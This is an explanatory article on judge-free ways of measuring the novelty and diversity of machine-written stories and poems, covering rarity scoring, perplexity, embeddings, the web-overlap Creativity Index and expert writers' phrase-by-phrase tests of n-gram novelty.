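# Measuring the novelty and diversity of machine-written creative text without a judge

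## What it means to measure originality without a judge

Most researchers who study computer-written stories and poems use a judge to assess how original the writing is. The judge may be a reader, a panel of professional writers, or a language model (a program that has learned to predict text, like those behind chatbots) instructed to give a mark out of five. A judge-free measure instead computes how far a text differs from a stated set of other texts. The calculation is often simple, but deciding what the result means is harder, and the difficulty starts with the word "creative".

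### Novelty, appropriateness and rarity

Psychologists usually call a product creative when it is both new and valuable. This view is so widely accepted that they call it "the standard definition", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Some describe the second requirement as usefulness, effectiveness or fit. For writing, the most convenient term is appropriateness, meaning that the text makes sense and suits its context. This requirement excludes gibberish, such as a random string of letters that may never have occurred before but that nobody would call creative. Immanuel Kant, whom many scholars cite as a forerunner of the definition, observed in 1790 that "there can be original nonsense".

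Some philosophers reject the value half. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to torture them. Nobody rejects the novelty half, but philosophers ask to whom a thing must be new. Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first. A computer program has no access to what a writer had already thought of and no complete record of history, so anyone who computes novelty can only measure how a text differs from a particular collection of texts.

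Psychologists were measuring originality without a judge long before language models existed. In the alternate uses task, a standard test of creative thinking, people get a few minutes to list unusual uses for a knife or a brick. Researchers usually score the originality of an answer by its statistical rarity, an approach that *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests* (Forthmann, Paek and colleagues, 2020) traces to work by Wilson, Guilford and Christensen in 1953. If two people out of five suggest using the knife as a screwdriver, the answer has a relative frequency of 0.40 and a rarity of 0.60. A stricter rule, uniqueness scoring, gives one point to an answer that nobody else in the sample gave and zero to any other.

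The same answer can lose its uniqueness as the sample grows, a problem with uniqueness scoring that *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) points out. In a sample of 20 people, most answers are unique, but many of them stop being unique when 200 more people are added. Every kind of novelty score likewise depends on both the answer and the sample it is compared with.

### Why do without a judge

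Ratings take a lot of work. Silvia and colleagues had 226 students spend three minutes on each of two tasks, and three research assistants then had to produce 9,672 ratings. Literary prose is even more expensive to rate. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), professional writers close-read passages of about 400 words in batches of ten. Each writer earned roughly $100 per batch, which took two to three hours to read. With three writers on each batch, 100 passages cost about $3,000.

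Paying raters also doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, Beaty and Johnson (2020) name labour and disagreement between raters as the two standing problems of creativity testing. They add that undergraduates who score thousands of answers get tired and score less reliably. People who labelled 100 samples for *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) agreed substantially more often about quality than about diversity, meaning how much the texts in a set differ from one another.

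Language models are cheap judges, but they have biases of their own, and *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model judging the same text three times was consistent only 40% of the time. Model judges do better at ranking whole story-writing systems. Their ratings of individual stories correlate only moderately or weakly with human ratings, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). Human and model judges also can't detect that many stories share a plot if they judge each story in isolation.

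### One poem, four comparisons

Judge-free measures differ most in what they compare a text with. An invented case shows how much hangs on the choice. Someone asks a chatbot for a two-line poem about the sea and gets this:

> The sea is a librarian of the drowned.
> The tide is a clerk who files the dead.

The first comparison is with existing text, for which the web is the obvious stand-in. The poem's first line contains four runs of five consecutive words, and the second contains five. Suppose a web search finds two of the nine, "is a librarian of the" on a college staff page and "a clerk who files the" in a court manual. The other seven don't appear, so the poem is mostly new when measured against the web.

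The poem is repetitive because its two sentences make the same point, that the water keeps records of dead people.

Comparing the poem with the chatbot's other answers to the same prompt gives a different result again. Suppose the chatbot gets the request 100 times and casts the sea as a librarian, archivist or other keeper of records in 40 of its poems. A relative frequency of 0.40 is very high for a subject as wide as the sea, so by this comparison the poem is a cliché.

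The remaining comparison is with texts by other people. Suppose 200 people write sea poems without a machine's help, and one of them thinks of a record-keeper. The idea's relative frequency is 0.005 and its rarity is 0.995, so it is very unusual among human poems.

All four results are correct, and they conflict only if someone reports "originality" without naming the comparison set. The human comparison is the easiest to change. If all 200 people had used the same chatbot and kept what it gave them, about 80 would have handed in a record-keeper. Knowing how varied a model's outputs are is not enough to tell whether people who share the model end up more alike than they would have been anyway. As *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues, one also needs to know how much people converge without AI.

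Each kind of comparison set can be wide or narrow. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short Persian literary texts, defines global originality as rarity in the language at large and local originality as distance from other texts on the same topic. For example, mentions of drowned people are rare in English as a whole but ordinary in poems about the sea. Dhingra argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) that the value of variety depends on the task, since users want different stories from a chatbot but the same capital of France every time.

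None of the four comparisons tests for appropriateness. Shuffling the poem's first line into "drowned a the librarian sea of is the" would raise its novelty score, because the web search would almost certainly find no matches in it.

### The basic tools

A run of n consecutive words is an n-gram, so the web search above used 5-grams. The choice of n matters because short n-grams such as "the sea is" recur very often, while long ones very rarely do. Matching is usually literal, so "the ocean is a librarian" and "the sea is a librarian" count as different 5-grams, though any reader would call them the same idea. An n-gram score can therefore rise when only the wording changes, a weakness that *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) lists among the limits of its own metrics.

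Perplexity expresses how unexpected a text's words are, on average, to a given language model. The model assigns each word a probability in light of the words before it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

If a model assigns three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options at each step, according to the interpretation in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026). (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) "The sea is a librarian" has a higher perplexity than "the sea is blue", but a typing error also raises perplexity.

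The probabilities can come from word counts instead of a language model. Saakyan and colleagues count in a reference corpus, the existing text against which they measure novelty. If "the sea is a" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "librarian" follows it once, the probability of "librarian" is 1/1,000. If the corpus lacks the full run of preceding words, they drop words from the start of the run until the corpus contains the rest.

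An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a trained model computes for a word, sentence or story. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Models learn these similarities from the contexts in which words appear. In Beaty and Johnson's example, "hammer" and "nail" score as similar because they appear in similar contexts, while "hammer" and "tissue" do not. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of their lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With toy embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is very close, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which means unrelated.

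Tutone and colleagues measure how varied a single story is by averaging the cosine similarity over every pair of its sentences and subtracting that average from 1, which turns similarity into distance. A result near 0 means that the story keeps repeating itself, and a result near 1 means that its sentences are unrelated. They expect good stories to fall somewhere in between, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more creative story.

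The last tool, rank correlation, compares the measures with people's judgments. It shows how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same texts, from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exact reverse). If readers rank four stories A, B, C, D and a measure ranks them A, C, B, D, Spearman's correlation, the most common version, is 0.8. Because only the order counts, the scores can be on different scales, such as perplexity and readers' ratings out of 5.

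### Judge-free by degrees

Counting n-grams involves no judgement once somebody has picked the corpus and n. Counting ideas requires judgement because someone or something must decide when two ideas are the same. Silvia and colleagues mention having to decide whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are separate answers. Forthmann and colleagues treated drinking milk and drinking juice as one use for a cup. Another team might have counted them separately and got higher rarity scores from the same data.

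Recent measures often use a trained classifier or a language model for this matching. *GENIE* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin and New York University, breaks stories down into features such as plot and setting. One model writes questions about the prompt, a program collects each story's answers, and another model rates how similar two stories' answers are on a four-point scale. A story's novelty on plot is the average dissimilarity between its plot answers and those of the other stories. The second model rates only the similarity of short answers, not the creativity of a story, and people can check its ratings. Over 3,000 pairs of answers, agreement between the model and human annotators was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.59 among the annotators themselves.

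Even so, *GENIE* relies on a little judging. Before scoring the stories, it used another model to rate their coherence and discarded the worst, because incoherent stories can look highly novel. Without this crude test of appropriateness, the measure would reward what Kant called "original nonsense".

### Two separate questions

Researchers can test whether a judge-free measure detects something real by changing a text in a known way and watching the score. *GENIE* reports that rewriting stories to change a single feature shifted the novelty score for that feature, while paraphrasing them produced no significant change. A measure that detects something real can still be imprecise. Uniqueness scoring rewards answers that only one person gave, but in a sample of about 200 people, Forthmann and colleagues found that the estimated frequency of such answers had a reliability of only around 0.5,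 where 1 would mean no measurement error.

Whether the measure agrees with what people perceive as original is a separate question. *Mathematical Creativity in Adults* reports rarity scores and human creativity ratings for answers to four mathematical tasks. The two correlated at between 0.29 and 0.47. Common answers hardly ever got high ratings, but many rare answers got low ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the standard definition if rarity captures novelty but not appropriateness, although short answers to maths problems are very different from stories.

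A measure can pass either test and fail the other. The count of 40 record-keepers in 100 sea poems is still correct even if every reader finds the librarian fresh. Conversely, a score might correlate with readers' ratings only because it rises with length and readers like longer stories. *One Model, Many Modes* flags text length as a possible confound.

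## The Creativity Index: overlap with text on the web

The web search found only two of the sea poem's nine 5-grams, which made the poem look mostly new. But those two matches cover ten of its 17 words, so anyone could rebuild more than half of the poem from phrases on the web. The Creativity Index measures how little of a text could be rebuilt this way. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Ximing Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test the hypothesis that much of the apparent creativity of language models comes from human writing on the web. If so, a search should find more of a chatbot's phrases than of a good novelist's.

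### From matching phrases to a score

The building block is L-uniqueness, where L is the shortest match that counts. A word is unique at a given L if no run of L or more words that includes it occurs in the reference corpus. L-uniqueness is the share of such words in the text x:

uniq(x, L) = (words of x outside every matching run of L or more words) / (all words of x).

The invented sentence "the moon folded its letters and slept under the sea" has ten words. If "and slept under the sea" occurs in the corpus and no other run of five or more words does, the match at L = 5 covers five of the ten words, so uniqueness is 0.5. At L = 6 and L = 7 nothing matches, so uniqueness is 1 at each. The sum over these three lengths is 2.5.

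The Creativity Index is a sum of this kind, normally from L = 5 to L = 12:

Creativity Index = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12).

The moon sentence scores 7.5 out of a possible 8. Ximing Lu and colleagues chose the range because most texts, human or machine, have a uniqueness near 0 up to L = 5 and near 1 from L = 12. Because the index adds up uniqueness at each length, a long match lowers the score more than a short one. Words in a copied run of 12 count as unoriginal at all eight lengths, while words in a chance match of five do so at only one.

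### How DJ Search finds the matches

DJ Search needs at most two lookups per word, or 512 for a text of 256 words, about the length used in the study. Looking up every run of five or more words in that text would take almost 32,000 lookups, and this number grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

With exact matching, if a run of words is missing from the corpus, every longer run that contains it is missing too, so the program can skip many lookups. It keeps one pointer at the start of the current run and another at its end. When it finds the run in the corpus, it moves the end pointer forward one word and tries the longer run. When it doesn't, it moves the start pointer forward one word, and moves the end pointer as well if the run would otherwise be shorter than five words. Neither pointer moves back, so the number of lookups can't exceed twice the number of words in the text.

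For the moon sentence, the program first tries "the moon folded its letters", then "moon folded its letters and", and so on. The sixth lookup finds "and slept under the sea", and the search stops because the sentence ends there. Looking up every run of five or more words would have taken 21 lookups.

Each lookup starts with Infini-gram, an index that finds exact matches in a huge corpus within milliseconds. If there are none, the program can search for a close paraphrase using Word Mover's Distance. To compare two phrases, it drops common words such as "the" and "on", then pairs each remaining word in one phrase with the most similar word in the other, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It subtracts each similarity from 1 and averages the results, then repeats this in the other direction and keeps the larger average.

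For example, if the embeddings of "ocean" and "sea" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance between those words is 0.1. The distance for "librarian" is 0, so "the ocean is a librarian" and "the sea is a librarian" are 0.05 apart and would probably count as a match. The formula ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a distance of 0. The paper gives the threshold for a match as 0.95, which is presumably a similarity, because almost any two phrases are less than 0.95 apart.

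Searching for paraphrases takes far more computing than searching for exact matches, even though the program can compute the similarity of every pair of words in advance. The program therefore looks for paraphrases only in the documents whose keywords best match the text.

### Published authors against early chatbots

The first results are now a piece of history. Ximing Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct, all of them several generations old by the end of 2026. The human texts were 100 excerpts from novels, 100 popular modern poems and 100 famous speeches. Each model got the opening sentence or line of a human text and a request to continue it as a novel, poem or speech, which made 600 texts per genre. The reference corpus was RedPajama, a public collection of English web pages. (The paper puts its size at 900 million documents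 in the main text and 100 billion in an appendix.)

With exact matches only, the human texts scored 52.2% higher than the machine texts in novels, 31.1% higher in poems and 115.3% higher in speeches. The paper's headline figure of 66.2% is the average of the three. The models' scores hardly differed. Giving ChatGPT instructions such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to its scores.

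When near matches were counted as well as exact ones, the human lead in novels grew from 52.2% to 102.5%. Exact matching had evidently counted some of the machines' longer phrases as new when they were paraphrases of text on the web. At L = 11, for instance, the gap in uniqueness between the human novels and OLMo's was 3.7% with exact matches alone and 16.3% with near matches included.

The matches in machine texts also came from fewer web documents. Ximing Lu and colleagues counted how many documents it took to account for half the words in an excerpt from a novel. The average was 13.4 for machine texts and 41.2 for human ones. A machine text was therefore more likely to resemble a particular existing page.

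A famous speech that is already in the corpus would match itself and score zero, so for the poems and speeches, the researchers removed every document that seemed to copy, quote or cite the text. If a document shared at least 90% of the text's words in the same order, they treated it as a copy, and if it shared between 30% and 90%, they had LLaMA 2 Chat decide. They also removed any page that named the author or title, treating it as a citation. This could raise the human writers' scores a little, since such a page may contain ordinary phrases that would have matched. The novels needed no filter because they came out after the corpus was collected, but their scores may also be higher if they used names and expressions too recent to be in it.

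A more important limit is the choice of human writers. The human texts were popular poems, famous speeches and work by published novelists, while the machine texts were whatever the model produced when asked. Ximing Lu and colleagues acknowledge that much human writing is mediocre and say they wanted to compare models with accomplished authors. Their result supports the claim that accomplished authors reused fewer web phrases than these models did, but it doesn't show that the average person would have done the same.

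### Preference training: style or content?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ximing Lu and colleagues compared GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo before and after this step. In novel writing, the Creativity Index fell by an average of 30.1% when it counted exact matches alone, but by only 8.9% when it also counted near matches.

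An example shows how the two figures can differ so much. Suppose the web contains "the sea carried her home", and a model writes "the ocean carried her home" before preference training and "the sea carried her home" after it. The exact-match score falls because the new phrase is already on the web. The near-match score stays the same because both phrases were already close to existing text. The gap between 30.1% and 8.9% suggests that preference training changed the models' wording more than their content. The researchers similarly guess that the models had settled into a style that people liked.

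"Content" has a narrow meaning here, though, because near matching can detect that two short phrases mean roughly the same thing but not that two stories have the same plot. A model's plots could have become much more repetitive without changing the 8.9%.

Some of the fall may also have come from better writing. Models that have had no further training often ramble, and rambling produces word sequences that nobody has written before. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, excluded the version of a newer OLMo model that had no further training because its stories were incoherent. A model that became more coherent would therefore score as less creative on the Creativity Index. Even among fluent phrases, novelty is a poor guide to what experts find creative. About 91% of the expressions that Saakyan and colleagues classed as highly novel did not strike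 their expert readers as creative.

D K and Hatzel contrast the finding that further training reduces novelty with a result from Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), who used a similar measure based on unseen and task-specific n-grams. Padmakumar and colleagues found that training after the web-text stage raised novelty above the average human level.

### Differences among human authors, and a detector

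Scores on the index also differed between groups of human writers. Across samples of 3,000 texts, classic literature scored 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction and 13.8% higher than books published in 2023. Ximing Lu and colleagues suggest that the classics have more complex themes, more inventive techniques and richer language. The age of the classics could also be part of the explanation, since Dickens used words and sentence patterns that are rare on the modern web but were more common in his day. Differences within a group could be larger than differences between groups. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, although both are young adult novels.

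Because human texts scored higher, the researchers also tried the index as a detector of machine writing, adding news articles and mathematical proofs to the test. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen human text scores above a randomly chosen machine text. By this measure, the index beat DetectGPT, the best earlier detector that needs no training examples, by 30.2%. It also beat Ghostbuster, a detector trained on thousands of ChatGPT texts, in five of six kinds of writing.

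This success is good evidence that the index picked up a consistent difference between people and the chatbots of the time, but weaker evidence that the difference was creativity. A detector can work by using any habit that separates the two groups, including frequent use of stock phrases that readers might not notice or mind.

### Text that the corpus lacks

An index based on web matches can only find phrases that are in its corpus. Companies such as OpenAI also train on private data, and a model that copies from a private document will look original if the document isn't on the public web. For the older models, this makes humans' lead look smaller than it is, so it doesn't undermine the main result.

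GPT-4 was harder to score because its training data ran about two years past the end of RedPajama, and Ximing Lu and colleagues expected this to inflate its score badly. They built a different corpus by taking 150,000 sentences from RedPajama and having three smaller models with more recent training data, from the Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral families, continue each one. Measured against these continuations, human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's.

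With this workaround, the index measures overlap with the output of other language models instead of text on the web. The 30.3% therefore shows that GPT-4 wrote more like those models than the novelists did, but GPT-4 could resemble them without copying anything from the web. The researchers also had to shorten the range of L to 5–7, because almost nothing in the new corpus matched at longer lengths. For both reasons, the 30.3% is not comparable with the 52.2% for the older models.

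### How much the range of lengths matters

The choice of range can greatly change the percentage difference between two scores. Compare the moon sentence with another ten-word sentence that has no matches. At L = 5 alone, the scores are 0.5 and 1, so the second is 100% higher. Over L = 5–7, they are 2.5 and 3, a difference of 20%. Over the full range of 5–12, they are 7.5 and 8, a difference of under 7%. The percentage shrinks because each longer length adds one point to both scores.

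*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found the same effect in real texts. Its first author, Li-Chun Lu, was not a co-author of the original study. Lu and colleagues scored 150 human-written and 150 machine-written plot summaries against two public corpora. They averaged L-uniqueness over each range instead of summing it, which doesn't affect the percentages. The leads below are calculated from their rounded scores.

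| Corpus | Range of L | Human | Machine | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (validation part) | 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 | 38% |
| Pile (validation part) | 5–7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 15% |
| Pile (validation part) | 5–9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Pile (validation part) | 5–11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 6% |
| Dolma (sample) | 5 only | 0.48 | 0.26 | 85% |
| Dolma (sample) | 5–7 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 36% |
| Dolma (sample) | 5–9 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 19% |
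| Dolma (sample) | 5–11 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 12% |

With the Dolma sample, the difference between human and machine scores is 0.19 for lengths 5–7 but 0.09 for lengths 5–11. The human summaries score higher in every row of the table, by 6% to 85%, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. Selection may explain part of this lead, because the researchers left out the summaries of well-known films to keep copies of them from affecting the scores. In the two domains outside creative writing, the index did not separate creative from uncreative texts.

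This doesn't mean the original range of 5–12 was wrong. A larger corpus contains more long matches, so longer lengths are still informative. But a range that suits one corpus may not suit another, so a statement such as "humans score 52.2% higher" means little unless the range and the corpus are both given.

The near-match results have had less scrutiny. Li-Chun Lu and colleagues found the original paraphrase search too slow for their data, so they built a substitute from a language model's embeddings. On 30 human and 30 machine summaries, it gave scores of 0.93 and 0.92 for lengths 5–7. Both are higher than the exact-match scores, but they should be lower, because a search that accepts paraphrases as well as exact copies should find more matches. The substitute is therefore a weak test of the original method, and the figures of 102.5% and 8.9% still come from a single study.

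### Earlier measures of n-gram novelty

Before the Creativity Index existed, McCoy and colleagues (2021) compared models' n-grams with their training data in a set of analyses called RAVEN. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) reports that the small models in that work produced fewer new short n-grams than people did, but more new long ones. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse in the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a corpus about 30 times as large. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8% of 2-grams were new, against 5% in human text, but only 93% of 10-grams were new, against 98%. Their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, can look up n-grams of any length in a time that doesn't depend on corpus size.

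These measures count new n-grams, while the Creativity Index counts words outside any match. Five of the moon sentence's six 5-grams are new, which gives a novelty of 0.83, but its L-uniqueness at L = 5 is only 0.5. Merrill and colleagues could also search all of the model's training data, which is usually not possible with the Creativity Index. Many of the long runs of text that Pythia copied were software licences and standard pieces of code, which have little to do with creative writing.

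Their work also shows how easily copied text can distort a human baseline. They first used human documents that the Pile's creators had held back from training, and found that a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. Matches that long are very unlikely to be chance, so the corpus must have contained copies. They therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. Ximing Lu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by filtering out copies of famous speeches.

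The two studies got different results from changing a model's settings. Lowering Pythia's temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely next words more often, cut the share of new 10-grams from 93% to 71%. Ximing Lu and colleagues varied a related setting in ChatGPT and found no significant effect. Preference training may already have narrowed ChatGPT's choices so much that changing the setting made little difference, though neither study tested this.

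### Scores for newer models

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, applied the index to 17 models, five of which came out in 2025. They used 300 opening lines from the original study's novels, poems and speeches. They counted only exact matches, added up the results for lengths 5–12, and divided by 8 to get a score between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 0.69, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 0.63 and GPT-4.1 at 0.61. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.57. The ten smaller models that researchers can run on their own machines all scored below 0.50.

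Every model scored highest on poems and lowest on speeches. This fits the original finding that the human lead was smallest in poems and largest in speeches. Expressing the lead as a percentage exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the gap between human and machine is divided by the machine's score, so the same gap gives a larger percentage when that score is low.

A high score may partly reflect recent training data, since phrases a model learned from newer pages won't be in an older corpus. Hou and colleagues warn that this could favour later models. But release dates can't explain the whole ranking. Llama 3.3 70B came out in the same month as DeepSeek-V3 and scored only 0.43. Size doesn't explain it either, at least within families. Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Llama shows the same pattern.

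The 17-model comparison has no human texts, so it can't show whether published authors still score higher than chatbots, as they did with the early ones. Tutone and colleagues scored human and machine stories together in 2026, but the index correlated at only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

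## Expert writers test n-gram novelty phrase by phrase

Saakyan and colleagues tested n-gram novelty by asking 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely and judge them phrase by phrase. They then compared these judgments with how rare each phrase was in trillions of words of text. Ratings of whole stories can't show which phrases a novelty score gets wrong, because readers respond to plot, characters and style all at once.

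### Three questions about each phrase

Fifty passages came from stories in *The New Yorker*. The researchers summarized each passage in one sentence and asked a language model to write a passage of about the same length from that summary, in the original author's style. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 25 of these passages, and its larger successor OLMo-2 wrote the other 25. Three writers read each of the 100 human and machine passages.

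A program cut the passages into phrases, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them. For each highlighted phrase, the writers said whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in its context, and whether it was novel. The first two questions measure appropriateness. "Alice was happy", for example, makes sense on its own but not straight after a sentence about her misery. If a writer answered yes to all three, the phrase counted as creative for that writer. Writers could also mark creative phrases that the program hadn't highlighted.

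The main study produced 7,542 judgements of 2,514 phrases. A small follow-up with passages by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of August 2025, brought the totals to 8,618 judgements and 2,783 phrases.

The writers seldom called a phrase novel, and they seldom chose the same ones. In the main study, only 7% of the judgements were "novel". These roughly 530 votes were spread over 427 phrases, so at least two-thirds of those phrases were called novel by just one of their three readers. Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 about novelty, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected from coin tosses. They chose this scale because the usual ones can give misleadingly low values when one answer is rare. But in such cases this scale gives high values even to random choices. Writers who each marked a random 7% of the phrases as novel would score about 0.74, because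 they would agree on "no" for most phrases. A computed measure gives each phrase a single score, so it can't match all three experts when they disagree.

### Novelty from corpus counts

The novelty score in this study is perplexity based on word counts. The Creativity Index checks only whether a run of words occurs in the corpus, while perplexity also reflects how often it occurs.

Suppose the last three words of a phrase have probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, given the words before them. Their product is one in a million, and the perplexity of the three words is the cube root of a million, which is 100. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 1/10 lowers the perplexity to about 22. One surprising word can therefore make a short phrase look very novel.

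The counts come from the same index that DJ Search uses, introduced in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). If a word never follows the preceding words in the corpus, its probability is zero and the perplexity is infinite. *Infini-gram* avoids this by mixing the count-based probabilities with a language model's. A score that uses counts alone needs another rule for these words, and that rule matters most for the most novel combinations.

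Perplexity also has a few very large values that could dominate an average. Saakyan and colleagues therefore took its logarithm and rescaled the result so that a phrase of average novelty scores 0. One unit on the new scale is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

The researchers used the two OLMo models because the training text of both is public. They could compare each phrase with the model's own training corpus (2.6 trillion tokens for the older model and 4.2 trillion for the newer one), so a phrase copied from private data couldn't pass as new.

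To check that the passages from *The New Yorker* were absent from these corpora, the researchers searched for rare names and for runs of 15 words from the beginning, middle and end of each passage. The check missed two passages because the search service was unstable, and the researchers dropped them from the statistical analysis.

### Why a real association makes a poor detector

The analysis estimated p, the probability that a writer judges a phrase creative, with an equation of this form:

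ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.29 + 0.67 × novelty + adjustments for the text's source, the writer and the passage.

The odds are p / (1 − p). Each standard deviation of novelty adds 0.67 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.95. For a phrase from *The New Yorker* and a typical writer, the probability p rises from 3.6% at average novelty to 6.8% one standard deviation higher. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

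Yet about 91% of the phrases in the most novel quarter did not count as creative. About a quarter of the creative phrases also had below-average novelty, and 7% were in the least novel quarter. One of them was "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer praised for its blunt honesty about a character's mind. The four words are ordinary, and their effect depends on the surrounding story, which the phrase's n-grams don't include.

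Novelty can be strongly associated with creativity and still be a poor way to find creative phrases, as a hypothetical set of 1,000 phrases shows. The set roughly follows the study's proportions, and 50 of its phrases are creative.

| Novelty | Phrases | Creative | Not creative | Share not creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most novel quarter | 250 | 23 | 227 | 91% |
| Second quarter | 250 | 15 | 235 | 94% |
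| Third quarter | 250 | 8 | 242 | 97% |
| Least novel quarter | 250 | 4 | 246 | 98% |
| All phrases | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 95% |

A phrase in the top quarter is almost six times as likely to be creative as one in the bottom quarter. But selecting only the top quarter would include 227 uncreative phrases and miss 27 of the 50 creative ones.

Much of the 91% follows from creative phrases being rare. If a perfect measure put all 50 creative phrases at the top of the list, the other 200 phrases in the top quarter, or 80%, would still be uncreative. A random ranking would leave 95% uncreative, so the 91% is closer to the result of a random ranking than to that of a perfect one.

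In the table, the odds of being creative are 2.7 times as high for the most novel quarter of phrases as for the rest. If that ratio stayed the same but half of the 1,000 phrases were creative, 170 of the 250 most novel phrases would be creative, and only 32% would not.

Geneticists have met the same problem. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) examines a test based on three gene variants linked to an eye disease, two of which roughly triple the odds of the disease. In an age group where 15% of people have the disease, 30% of those the test classes as high-risk have it. With the same test, that figure falls to 12% where the disease affects 5.5% of people, and to 3% where it affects 1.5%.

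Novel metaphors are rare too. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) used 15,155 metaphorical words, of which only 353 count as novel according to human ratings. They scored each word by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal. A randomly chosen novel metaphor had higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one between 74% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. But because only about one in 43 of the metaphors is novel, a list of the most surprising words could still consist mostly of conventional ones.

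Some of the association may come from rare words instead of unexpected combinations. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) found that a word's rarity in general English had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings of the same metaphors, compared with only 0.45 for surprisal in the best of eight fully trained models. Saakyan and colleagues' equation has no term for word frequency, so it can't distinguish an inventive phrase from one that merely contains an unusual word.

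The choice of phrases may also have contributed to the association. The program found the shortest length at which any of a phrase's n-grams were missing from the corpus, and highlighted the phrase only if at least 15% of its n-grams of that length were missing. The writers therefore gave direct answers only about phrases that were somewhat novel. For the rest, the researchers counted the lack of an answer as "not creative", which brought the total to 15,982 judgements.

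A writer's failure to mark a phrase is weak evidence that it isn't creative, because people may overlook a good phrase if nobody asks about it. Writers called 7% of the highlighted phrases novel but marked only 226 others unprompted, under 3% of the remaining judgements. If the highlighting caused part of this difference, the true association is weaker than 1.95, and more creative phrases have low n-gram novelty than the writers marked.

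### Novel phrases that don't fit their context

Novelty could also be a misleading measure if unusual wording makes less sense. To test this, Saakyan and colleagues excluded phrases that made no sense on their own and checked whether the rest fitted their context. Novelty made no detectable difference in the human passages. In the machine passages, each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds that a phrase fitted its context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2.

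Most phrases fitted even when their novelty was high. For a typical writer, the equation implies that an OLMo-2 phrase fits 98.7% of the time at average novelty, slightly more often than a human one, and 96.8% of the time at two standard deviations above average. The share that doesn't fit therefore more than doubles, from 1.3% to 3.2%. OLMo's phrases fitted less often, about 92% of the time at average novelty and 89% at the higher level. The evidence for a decline is stronger for OLMo-2, since OLMo's decline was not significantly different from the flat human trend.

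The follow-up found a similar trend in GPT-5 and Claude, but neither decline was statistically significant. Each model wrote only five passages, and writers made only 43 judgements that a GPT-5 phrase didn't fit and 12 that a Claude phrase didn't. The novelty scores were also less exact because both models' training data is private. One rejected phrase, from GPT-5, described a character who prayed "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Its novelty was more than two standard deviations above average. A count-based measure can't distinguish this kind of strangeness from the kind that writers admire.

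For each of the four models, the odds that writers judged a phrase creative were about half to three-fifths of the odds for human phrases. Novelty doesn't seem to explain this gap. When the researchers compared human and OLMo phrases of equal novelty, the odds for both OLMo models were still little more than half the human odds. A model could therefore match the human authors on corpus novelty and still produce fewer phrases that experts find creative.

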